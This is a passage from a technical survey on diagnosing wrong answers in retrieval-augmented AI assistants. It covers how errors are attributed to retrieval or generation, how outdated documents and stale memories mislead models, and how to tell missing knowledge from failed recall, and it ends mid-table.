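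Later systems automate this division. Apart from formatting errors, *Doctor-RAG* (2026) labels an agent's error as a reasoning error if the evidence was sufficient and as a search or retrieval error if it was not. Misjudging sufficiency therefore assigns the error to the wrong component. *S2G-RAG* (2026) trained a judge that wrongly passed 6.44% of insufficient texts in HotpotQA and wrongly rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. At those rates, if 100 wrong answers were split evenly between sufficient and insufficient text, the judge would attribute about 16 model errors to the retriever and about 3 retrieval errors to the model. An engineer would then count 63 retrieval failures and 37 model failures instead of 50 of each.

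More capable judges still make mistakes. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) reran Joren and colleagues' prompt on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, using pairs of cases in which only one had sufficient evidence. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the sufficient case higher, with ties counting half. Luna scored 0.784, where chance is 0.5. This isn't comparable with the earlier 93%, because the judge only answers yes or no, and it gave both cases the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

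Chen, Hua and Xiao's own scorer, RINSE, reached 0.837. It combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state suggests that the passages together are sufficient. It takes about 37 milliseconds per question, so a system could run it before generating an answer.

They also found that a badly built test can make a judge look much better than it is. If the insufficient cases pair a passage with an unrelated question, counting the words the two share identifies the sufficient cases almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. If people instead write questions that relate to the passage but can't be answered from it, the same method scores 0.573.

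The choice of insufficient text may also explain why studies disagree about how readily models decline to answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, but they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of those questions. Under a similar instruction, Setiawan's models answered at most 1% of questions when other search results replaced the supporting passages. Many of Chen, Hua and Xiao's cases kept part of the needed evidence, which probably leads to more answers than text merely on the same subject.

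Sufficient text can also be wrong. Setiawan took a passage naming Tami Lynn as the singer of a song and replaced the name with Anne Archer. Models told to decline if the context lacked enough information answered 41.6% of the questions whose passages had been altered this way, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The altered passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, so dividing errors by sufficiency would attribute the repeated errors to the model. Errors from last year's sale page would also be attributed to the model, because the page clearly answers the customer's question.

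### Tracing an error back through the pipeline

Engineers need more than a two-way split between retriever and model to know which part of the search to repair. Leung and colleagues built RAGEC, a classifier that assigns each wrong answer to one of four stages and then to one of the team's 16 error types.

| Stage | Error types |
|---|---|
| Chunking | Chunks too small; chunks too large and mixed; text separated from the context that explains it |
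| Retrieval | Needed chunks missed; chunks only loosely relevant; chunks that match the keywords but not the intent |
| Reranking | Needed chunks dropped; irrelevant chunks promoted |
| Generation | Answering when it should decline; fabricated content; relying on training knowledge; incomplete answer; misinterpreting the text; answering a different question; wrong order of events; wrong numbers |

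To find the stage, RAGEC needs to know which chunks the answer required. If the dataset does not mark them, a language model reads the source document ten times and RAGEC keeps the chunks it picks more than eight times. It then works backwards through the pipeline:

1. If more than half of the needed chunks reached the generator, the error belongs to generation. The same applies if RAGEC finds no needed chunks at all.
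2. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped a needed chunk that the retriever had returned, the error belongs to reranking.
3. Otherwise, a language model lists the concepts in the question and checks whether each appears in at least one needed chunk. If fewer than 80% do, the error belongs to chunking.
4. If none of these conditions holds, the error belongs to retrieval.

Suppose a customer asks the shop how long she has to return a sale jacket and who pays the postage. The question contains five concepts, and the full answer needs four chunks, covering the 14-day window, when it starts, the condition of the goods, and postage.

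| Needed chunks the retriever returned | Needed chunks the model received | Concepts found in the needed chunks | Stage blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Not checked | Generation |
| 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Not checked | Reranking |
| 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 | Chunking |
| 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 5 | Retrieval |

In the top row, the one missing chunk might be the one that gives the 14-day window. The model would then have had no way to answer the main question, yet RAGEC would attribute the error to generation. Leung and colleagues set the threshold at half because several chunks may contain the same answer, in which case the model doesn't need them all. But RAGEC only counts chunks, so it can't distinguish a redundant chunk from an essential one.

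Other work treats partial evidence more carefully. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool based on Barnett and colleagues' failure points, records a failure to extract the answer only if the model received all the needed evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined cases where an agent had found at least some of the key evidence and still answered wrongly. gpt-oss-120b had found only part of the evidence in 43.2% of its cases, so counting them all as failures to use evidence would understate retrieval failure.

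Leung and colleagues compared RAGEC's labels with their own on 377 errors and found 57.8% agreement on the stage. Always answering "retrieval", the most common human label, would have scored 43%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to about 0.41. Agreement on the 16 types was 40.3%.

RAGEC attributed errors to generation 122 times, while the human annotators did so 93 times. The annotators disagreed with 60 of RAGEC's 122 labels, and attributed 40 of those 60 errors to retrieval. By their judgement, RAGEC is right only about half the time when it attributes an error to the model.

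The annotators and RAGEC disagree partly because the annotators chose the earliest stage that showed a fault, while RAGEC checks the last stage first. If the retriever misses one of four chunks and the model also misreads the other three, the annotators would label the error as retrieval and RAGEC would label it as generation.

Agreement on the stage fell to 47.5% when Leung and colleagues had a language model work forwards instead, checking each stage from chunking onwards. Asking the model to choose from all 16 types at once gave 41.1%, slightly worse than always answering "retrieval". They ran these comparisons with GPT-4o-mini, and a current model might do better.

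RAGEC labelled only 34 of the 832 errors on its main English dataset, about 4%, as fabricated content. Leung and colleagues conclude that other faults may deserve more attention than hallucination. That is reasonable advice for choosing what to fix, but the count leaves out many fabrications. When the retriever misses a chunk and the model makes up the missing fact, RAGEC normally records a retrieval error. Leung and colleagues' description of missed retrieval includes models that "fabricate information to fill gaps". The 34 are roughly the cases in which the model fabricated something even though it had received most of the text it needed.

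The proportions also depend on the data, so a company can't assume that its own system's errors will be divided the same way. On a second dataset, about Wikipedia articles, generation caused 76% of errors, and chunking caused none because the dataset was already divided into self-contained passages. In a Chinese version of the main dataset, reranking caused 31% of errors, compared with 7% in English.

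RAGEC has no category for faulty documents, but it still assigns a stage to the errors they cause. If the shop's collection held only last year's sale page, RAGEC would class the wrong answer as a generation error, even though the model quoted the page correctly. This is because either the page counts as needed text and the model received it, or there was no needed text to find. The shop's bad instruction in history (d) would also lead to a generation error, because the right text reached the model.

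### What the repair study measured

Leung and colleagues used RAGEC's results to choose repairs for the main English dataset. They split documents at sentence boundaries instead of at a fixed length, and they increased the number of chunks the system retrieved and passed to the model. They made no repairs to the generation step. Errors fell from 832 to 534 out of 3,108 questions.

| Stage | Errors before | Share before | Errors after | Share after |
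|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 29% | 88 | 16% |
| Retrieval | 262 | 31% | 130 | 24% |
| Reranking | 59 | 7% | 28 | 5% |
| Generation | 272 | 33% | 288 | 54% |

After the repair, generation errors rose only slightly, from 8.8% of all questions to 9.3%. Their share of all errors rose because the other errors fell, and it would have risen to 53% even if generation errors had stayed at 272. A team that tracks its progress by shares will see another stage appear to get worse each time it successfully repairs one.

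The counts can also mislead because a repair can turn a retrieval error into a generation error. Suppose a question failed before the repair because the retriever missed three of its four chunks. After the repair, the model receives all four but misreads them. The answer is still wrong, but it now counts as a generation error. Passing more chunks to the model also makes it easier to cross RAGEC's threshold of half. So some of the 288 generation errors may previously have been counted as retrieval errors, while some of the original 272 may have disappeared. Among generation errors, fabricated content rose from 34 to 53 and misinterpretation fell from 178 to 164.

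To find out what happened, an engineer would need to compare each question's labels from the two versions of the system. Making one repair at a time would also help, since Leung and colleagues changed both the splitting and the number of chunks.

The fall in total errors is the most reliable result because it depends only on the automated grader, not on the stage labels. When people checked 406 answers that the grader had marked wrong, they agreed that 377 were wrong. But the fall in errors doesn't show that the diagnosis was necessary. Engineers often try better splitting and more chunks, and might have done so without RAGEC.

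### Which passages influenced the answer

RAGEC records which passages reached the model but not which ones the model used. Passage attribution estimates which ones it used. The simplest method removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the answer becomes.

Scoring each passage by removing it fails when passages repeat each other. Suppose the shop's retriever supplies two copies of last year's sale page. The model outputs "30 days" with probability 0.9 if it has either copy or both, and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each gets a score of 0, although together they produced the answer. The Shapley value works better here because it averages each copy's contribution over both orders of adding them. A copy adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets 0.4.

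*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called RAG-E. The model writes an answer with all the passages. RAG-E then holds that answer fixed and measures how likely each part of it is when the model has only some of the passages. Ten passages have 1,024 possible subsets, so RAG-E tests 100 of them and estimates the Shapley values from repeated samples of those results.

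RAG-E also estimates which words led the retriever to choose a document. It found that two retrievers designed to search by meaning still relied heavily on nouns and names. This fits Leung and colleagues' typhoon example, in which the missed passage never named the Philippines.

Randl and colleagues compared the order in which the retriever ranked ten passages with how much the generator used each one. They tested two retrievers with three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and counted two kinds of mismatch. In "wasted retrieval", the retriever's top passage is not among the three the generator uses most. This happened in 16.0% to 77.5% of questions, depending on the models and the dataset. In "noise distraction", the passage the generator uses most is not among the retriever's top three. This happened in 15.0% to 83.0% of questions.

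The highest rates came from PopQA, a set of questions about single facts. If a generator used passages at random, the retriever's top passage would fall outside the generator's top three 70% of the time. So in the worst combinations, the retriever's ranking barely predicted which passages the generator would use.

To summarise the match in one number, they propose a score called WARG. It counts a passage as used if its share of the influence is more than 1.5 times an equal share. If the generator used $h$ passages, and $\bar r$ is the average score that the retriever gave to a group of passages, then

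$$\text{WARG}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{used}}-\bar r_{\text{unused}}}{\bar r_{\text{top }h}-\bar r_{\text{rest}}}.$$

WARG is 1 if the generator used exactly the passages that the retriever ranked highest. Suppose the retriever gives five passages scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the generator uses the ones that scored 5 and 3. The used passages average 4 and the others 2.33, a difference of 1.67. The top two average 4.5 and the rest 2, a difference of 2.5. WARG is therefore 1.67 divided by 2.5, or about 0.67.

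Answers that contained a correct label were more than twice as likely to have a high WARG score as a low one on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI, whose questions each have several answers. Randl and colleagues warn that a high score is still not evidence that an answer is correct.

A passage's influence on an answer also doesn't make it the cause of an error. The names "wasted retrieval" and "noise distraction" fit only if the retriever ranked the passages correctly. Suppose it ranks the shop's full-price page first and the sale page fifth, and the model correctly answers from the sale page. RAG-E would count this as noise distraction, even though the model corrected the retriever's mistake.

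The opposite can happen in history (c). If the retriever ranks last year's page first and the model relies on it alone, WARG is 1 and the answer is wrong. In history (b) the influential page is the one on full-price goods, which is accurate. The fault is that the sale page was missing from the input, and RAG-E can't score a missing passage. An engineer can use the scores to decide which page to read first, but then has to check whether that page is current and applies to the customer's jacket.

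## Tests that separate outdated information from invention

Last year's sale page passes most of an engineer's usual checks because it is relevant and supports the answer. Engineers also repeat a question several times to catch invented details, which tend to vary between runs. But the assistant would probably answer "30 days" every time, since the figure comes from the page. The engineer needs a date to tell this answer from a correct one.

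### How often an outdated document overturns a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 questions whose official answers have changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. For example, US courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades under the *Chevron* doctrine, until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. Each question has a current answer, an answer that used to be right, and a dated official source.

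They first asked each model the questions without any documents and kept only those it answered correctly. They then added one outdated document and asked again. If $E_m$ is the set of questions that model $m$ answered correctly unaided, $\hat y_i$ is its new answer and $y_i^*$ is the current answer, the share of correct answers that the document overturned is

$$P_m=\frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i\in E_m}\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\neq y_i^*].$$

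This leaves out questions the model would have got wrong anyway, so the measure isolates the harm done by the document.

On the medical questions, 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's became wrong when the models were given an outdated document. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these figures to 66% and 75%. With a current document and the same instruction, six open models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without a document, and none of their correct answers became wrong.

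The rise to 66% and 75% is partly a specification failure, because the models were following an instruction to trust the document. An engineer who finds a similar instruction in the shop's prompt should test the assistant without it before concluding that the page alone is the cause.

These percentages come from only about 50 questions per model. The document was a single sentence giving a year and a recommendation, with no current document beside it, so the rates may not apply to a search that returns several full pages.

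More capable models also lost correct answers. When instructed to follow the document, Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers but only 17% of its correct software answers. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly unaided, but no longer answered 74 of them correctly when given one outdated document.

Asking the model whether a document is out of date was unreliable when Ahmed and colleagues tried it with the 87 medical questions. Llama-3.1-8B labelled every outdated recommendation as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled only one outdated recommendation as superseded and 76 as uncertain. Even a correct label didn't prevent errors. Llama could answer 53 questions unaided, but it failed 35 of them when told to follow a document that it had separately labelled superseded.

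### Changing only the date

A model might use an outdated document because it ignores the date, or because the date doesn't show that the document has expired. To examine this, Ahmed and colleagues used 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. Each model saw the same document, question, answer options and instructions twice. Only the date of the question differed, once before the change and once after it.

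Let $R_m(1)$ be how often model $m$ chose the old answer while the document was valid, and $R_m(0)$ how often it did so afterwards. The score is

$$G_m=R_m(1)-R_m(0).$$

A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. In two further versions, the prompt also included the date the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

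| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The larger models could apply an end date almost perfectly but rarely switched without one. This is partly because they lacked the information they needed. If someone asks a question in 2024 and the document dates from 2019, the two dates don't show whether anyone replaced the document in between. The shop's page would need "valid until 31 December", because "last updated in January" doesn't show whether the information is still current.

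An engineer can run a similar test on a real failure by adding the end date to the supplied page and asking again. If the shop's assistant stops giving the old figure, the missing end date contributed to the error. The assistant may still not give the right figure, because it would have to find the 14-day window somewhere, whereas Ahmed and colleagues gave the models both answers to choose from.

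Ranking newer documents higher helped only a little. For each question, Ahmed and colleagues put one current and two outdated documents in the index and scored them by

$$s=0.5\times\text{similarity}+0.5\times\text{recency}+0.1\times\text{notice},$$

where "notice" is 1 if the document has wording about replacement and 0 otherwise. With accurate dates, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two models and two subjects. But the models still lost between 53% and 61% of the answers they had got right unaided.

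One possible reason is that the formula scales recency across the whole index. If the oldest and newest pages are 20 years apart, a page that is one year newer gains only 0.025, and a slight difference in similarity can cancel that out. Without dates, results ranged from 4.0 points better to 1.1 points worse. When the dates were wrong, the ranking never selected the current document.

### When the search returns both versions

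Real collections often contain old and new versions of the same page. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared Wikipedia snapshots from June to November 2024 and generated 96,124 questions from facts that had changed. They also built a search engine that held current and past versions of the articles, and tested it on a sample of the questions.

In HoH, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87% when the search engine did not adjust for age. When it penalised older documents, the outdated share fell to 50%, but the current share fell to 70%. Penalising older documents may therefore replace some staleness errors with retrieval failures. The rates could be lower elsewhere, because the outdated documents in HoH are earlier versions of the same articles and unusually similar to the current ones.

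HoH also lets readers compare an outdated passage with an irrelevant one. In both rows below, the model received three passages, one of which had the current answer. The remaining responses expressed uncertainty.

| Other two passages | Llama-3.1-70B correct | Llama-3.1-70B wrong | Qwen2.5-7B correct | Qwen2.5-7B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the subject but without the answer | 93.0% | 4.3% | 77.2% | 4.1% |
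| One outdated, one without the answer | 81.1% | 14.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

The order of passages also mattered. Given one current and one outdated passage, Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly 34% of the time when the current passage came first and 9% when it came last. Llama-3.1-70B did better with the current passage first. An engineer who replaces a page to test for staleness should therefore put the replacement in the same position, or they could mistake an effect of order for an effect of age.

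Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested newer models with live web search. They used 144 questions about fast-changing facts, and the best model, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% correctly. After setting aside mistakes in the answer key and the grading, they diagnosed each wrong answer in three steps:

1. Check whether the search returned the pages with the answer, or others with the same information. If it did not, a judge model decides whether the search queries or the search engine was at fault.
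2. Ask the model again with only the right pages. If it still fails, the fault is in how it interprets them.
3. If it succeeds, ask again with the right pages plus the other pages from the original search. If it now fails, those other pages distracted it.

The method tests the model even when the search has failed, so, unlike RAGEC, it can find faults in both the search and the model. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures involved a fault after retrieval and 27.8% involved a fault in the queries or the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%.

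The percentages and significance tests are consistent with only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. Two human reviewers agreed closely with the labels (kappa of 0.93 over 94 errors), but they were checking the method's conclusions rather than diagnosing the errors from scratch, which probably made agreement more likely.

Most of the faults after retrieval were labelled distraction, but the distracting pages weren't necessarily out of date. Hu and colleagues also gave models fixed sets of pages. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the right pages. Adding outdated pages lowered its score by 6.3 points, while adding a mixture of outdated pages and pages that answered a slightly different question lowered it by 15.3. For example, a page might give a figure for the United States when the question asks about the whole world. An engineer would have to read the pages to know whether to remove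 an old one or help the model match pages to the question.

The 6.3-point drop is much smaller than the losses Ahmed and colleagues found, probably in part because the right page was also present and had a date. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates on the right and outdated pages, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Wrong date labels can therefore cause stale answers even when the search has found the right page.

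### Facts an agent saved earlier

Agents may also save facts from earlier conversations. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested whether an obsolete memory does more harm than an unrelated one. Each model received four numbered statements and an instruction that later statements replace earlier ones. The statements always included the newest fact. In one condition, the other three were unrelated to the question. In the other, an obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

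Across 74 questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the models repeated the obsolete fact. The experiment changed only one statement, so the cause is clearer than in most comparisons.

But the obsolete facts often matched what the models had learned in training. In one case the old statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the newer one named Thomas Kyd. A model might have answered "Beaumarchais" because the old statement was already familiar from training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using unfamiliar names.

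Information can become outdated even when no later statement directly contradicts it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a user who says she cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop planning her commute by bicycle, even though she never said she had stopped cycling. They wrote 400 such scenarios, and the best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

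The wording of the question made a large difference. When the old and new statements concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognised the change in 92% of cases if asked directly. If the question assumed that the old fact still held, Gemini corrected the assumption in only 30%. An engineer who asks "does she still cycle to work?" could therefore conclude that the agent's memory is fine, while asking for a plan to maintain her daily bike would expose the fault.

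In LightMem, a system that manages an agent's memories, the retrieved memories included the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but the agent still failed 99% of those questions. The fault often lay before retrieval, when LightMem saved the new information. It found the old memory in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those memories for an update.

Chao and colleagues built a system that, whenever it saves a new memory, checks which old ones no longer hold. With GPT-4o-mini, it answered 68.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. It scored only 32% to 43% when the user simply asked for something that depended on what had changed.

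A system may also save the model's internal state after the model reads a set of documents, so that it doesn't have to reread them for each question. Shepard (2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*. When a fact changed and Shepard supplied a correction beside the saved state, the model used the correction on only about a third of the questions that required combining two facts. After 512 revisions, it used the correction on fewer than a tenth.

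If the shop used such a saved state, an engineer could find the current page in the collection and wrongly conclude that the model had misread it. The log would need to show when the system built the saved state.

### Whether the old answer came from the page or from training

The no-text test from the previous section can also help separate context staleness from parametric staleness if the engineer has a dated list of past answers. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for people who have held a given office. Suppose a model's training data ends in June 2025, and a town's mayor was Adams until 2022, Brook from 2022 to January 2026, and Cole since then.

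| Model's answer without any text | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cole | Correct | Cole is the mayor now |
| Brook | Obsolete-current | Brook was mayor when the training data ended |
| Adams | Stale recall | Adams had already left office when the training data ended |
| Anyone else | Confabulation | The name fits no date on the list |

A newer model might correct the answer "Brook". The answer "Adams" suggests a different fault, since the training data could already have included Brook's election. The procedure counts an ambiguous match as no match, so it may label a badly written but genuine name as an invention.

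For the shop, the engineer would compare the answers with and without the page, and also check which version the system supplied.

| Answer without text | Page supplied | Answer with the page | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, or the model declines | Last year's | 30 days | Context staleness |
| 30 days | Last year's | 30 days | Either kind of staleness; supply the current page and ask again |
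| 30 days | Current | 30 days | Parametric staleness, or the model misread the page |
| 45 days, which was never the policy | None | Not applicable | Fabrication |

A match with an old answer isn't conclusive. Many shops allow 30 days for returns, so a model could invent that figure and match last year's policy by chance. The engineer could ask about a more unusual detail, such as a postage charge of £3.95 that appeared only on last year's page. If the model gives that figure without being shown any text, it almost certainly learned it in training.

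The engineer also has to get the list of past answers from outside the model. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current medical guidelines and on older versions of them. Their accuracy on the older versions was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones.

Some developers don't publish when a model's training data ends, which makes "Brook" and "Adams" harder to tell apart. There is still indirect evidence that models lag behind recent changes. Ahmed and colleagues asked 12 models, without giving them any documents, about 33 medical reversals from years before the models' release and 87 more recent ones. The models correctly answered 88% to 100% of the questions about older reversals and 61% to 90% of those about recent ones. The recent questions may also be harder, since the two sets are different.

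### When the answer key is out of date

An outdated answer key can make a correct answer look like any of these faults. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular sets of factual questions released between 2017 and 2023. For the questions whose answers can change, they compared each key with an answer from a web search in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the keys no longer matched. One key still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it.

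Across eight models, the old key marked a current answer wrong on 7.6% to 24.1% of the changeable questions. GPT-4o-mini's rate was at least 17% on all five sets. A team that scores with an old key could therefore underestimate a model because its answers are up to date.

Some of the mismatches are measurement errors, because a wrong search answer can make a valid key look outdated. When people checked 105 of the search results, they judged 89.5% of the answers accurate. The highest figure, 64%, is especially doubtful because it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time.

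BoolQ, which pairs each question with a passage, also shows how an outdated passage and an outdated answer key can hide an error. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the old key, but with them it agreed with current facts 12.2 points less often. If the shop tested its assistant with last year's page and last year's answer key, the assistant would pass by giving answers that are now wrong.

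Even newer question sets need this check. Hu and colleagues traced 86% of the mistakes they found in the answer keys for their fast-changing questions to changes in the facts or the supporting pages. For most questions, they also told the model which year to answer for. A shop could likewise give each entry in its answer key start and end dates, and grade each reply against the entry that applied when the customer asked.

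### What the system has to record

For documents, the basic record can be a short list of which document replaced which, and when, as in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). A document is out of date if another replaced it on or before the date the question asks about.

The system should also keep the full text of each version, because models are unreliable at reconstructing it from a list of changes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* cites earlier work in which language models produced the exact updated text of a law in 50% of cases after one amendment and in 21% after a chain of amendments.

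To diagnose history (c), the shop would need the following records.

| Record | What the engineer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Version of the page the model received | Whether the model answered from last year's page or this year's |
| Dates when each version took effect and stopped applying | Whether that page was valid when the customer asked |
| Link to the page that replaced it | Whether there was a current page to retrieve |
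| Time when the system copied the page into its index | Whether the shop had changed the page since |
| Time of retrieval | Whether the policy changed after the assistant answered |

Suppose the log shows that the model received version 3 after version 4 had taken effect. If version 4 was already in the index, the engineer should remove version 3 or change the ranking. If version 4 never reached the index, the update process failed, and changing the ranking would not help. If the assistant instead answered on the last day version 3 was in effect, its reply was correct at the time, even if the customer complained a week later. Tool results need timestamps too, since a stock level or a price can expire within minutes.

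In *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu (2026) attaches version numbers, validity dates and replacement links to each chunk in the index and uses them to rank results. On a small set of artificial policy documents, the share of outdated answers fell from 35.0% to 13.3%. Xu also cites an earlier system, VersionRAG, which reached 90% accuracy on questions about document versions, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

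However, Xu's ranking formula also penalises age. The date score of a valid document halves every 30 days, while an expired document receives a fixed score of 0.05. Applied as written, the formula would give a valid policy a lower date score than an expired one after about 130 days. The shop's sale policy might apply unchanged for years, so its ranking should depend on whether it still applies rather than its age.

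## Tests of whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it

Once an engineer has ruled out a failed search and outdated documents, the model may have answered wrongly because it never learned the fact, or it may have learned the fact and failed to use it. The difference matters most when the model has to answer from memory, such as when a customer asks the shop's assistant what a washing symbol on the jacket's label means. A model that never learned the symbols needs a reference document or an instruction to decline such questions, while one that did may only need a better prompt.

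### Asking the same question in different ways

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, proposed a two-step test:

1. Ask the question six times with an ordinary prompt, taking the model's most likely answer once and adding some randomness the other five times. If all six answers are correct, the model knows the fact. If none is correct, it lacks the fact. Set aside anything in between.
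2. For facts the model knows, ask again with an altered prompt. A wrong answer now is an error made despite knowledge.

The altered prompts ranged from telling the model to be factual and precise to starting with three wrong answers to other questions. Across four kinds of prompt, three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the ordinary prompt, but answered the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

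Simhi and colleagues argue that a model that lacks a fact should consult an outside source or decline to answer, while a model that has the fact may need only better prompting or a change to its internal computation. They tested this by adding another instruction to be factual, "regardless of any issues in the text". The instruction corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made when the model had the fact, but at most 3.2% of those made when it lacked the fact.

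The definitions account for part of this gap, because every question in the "known" group already had a prompt that produced the right answer. The new instruction closely resembled the mildest altered prompt, yet it corrected 17% to 34% of the errors made under that prompt, so some of these answers may change with almost any rewording.

A later study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), offers a check that doesn't depend on wording. It uses steering, which shifts the model's internal state towards its average state when answering correctly. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only if the model already has the fact. On one set of trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors where the model had the fact and 5% to 7% of errors where it lacked the fact. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering doesn't fix most errors of either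 kind. The models also made very different errors on facts they shared, so an engineer has to test the model the company uses.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, set a much lower bar for knowledge, treating a fact as accessible if the model gets it right under at least one paraphrase, change of instruction or sampling setting. Labels based on about ten paraphrases closely matched those based on 30. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 36% of the errors were not corrected by any version of the question. When they added a version that invited the model to say "I don't know", only 4% of errors remained uncorrected and confident in every version. Most of that drop came from errors where the model expressed uncertainty at least once.

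The two rules tend to err in opposite directions. A model that guesses at random among five plausible answers has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten tries ($1-0.8^{10}$), so Kim and colleagues' rule would usually count it as knowing the fact. A model that knows the fact but recalls it only one time in ten would fail all six of Simhi and colleagues' questions 53% of the time ($0.9^6$), and they would then label it ignorant.

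For the median question that Kim and colleagues counted as accessible, Gemma answered only 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama only 13%, so lucky guesses may matter in practice. They do warn about the opposite error, in which knowledge is counted as missing when a further paraphrase might have produced the right answer. The share of errors that no version corrects is therefore only an upper limit on missing knowledge.

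### Facts the model stores but cannot recall

More recent evidence suggests that large models have stored some of the well-documented facts they get wrong. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the missing name or detail. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the article's order (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model had to answer each question correctly more than half the time.

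GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the failures to 11–12%. Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-read pages and 99.5% from the most-read pages, but it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

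A model that scores zero out of six may have stored the fact but need time to reason, although Simhi and colleagues would call this ignorance. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. Ignorance is still common in small models. The Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters lacked 85% of the facts, while the one with 27 billion lacked 23%.

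Calderon and colleagues found that phrasing had no significant effect on scores across the whole set of facts. Those scores can stay the same while some answers become correct and others become wrong, so the finding does not necessarily conflict with the earlier results. Rewording the question is still worthwhile for an engineer diagnosing one wrong answer.

The high storage rates also apply only to facts from Wikipedia. A small shop's returns policy may not be in the training data, in which case reasoning cannot recover it.

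### Measuring how much the answers vary

The tests so far require the correct answer. Semantic entropy does not, because it measures only how much a model's answers differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the calculation:

1. Ask the same question $K$ times, with some randomness.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A separate language model makes this judgement, so "14 days" and "two weeks" should end up together.
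3. Divide the size of each group $C_k$ by $K$ to get its share $p_k$, and compute

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{|C_k|}{K}.$$

Suppose the shop's assistant has no policy text and has learned nothing about the shop. Asked ten times about the sale jacket, it says 30 days four times, 14 days three times, 28 days twice, and once that sale goods can't be returned. The entropy is

$$H=-(0.4\ln0.4+0.3\ln0.3+0.2\ln0.2+0.1\ln0.1)\approx1.28.$$

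The highest possible value, with ten different answers, is about 2.30. The table compares this with three other invented cases.

| What the model has | Ten answers | Entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
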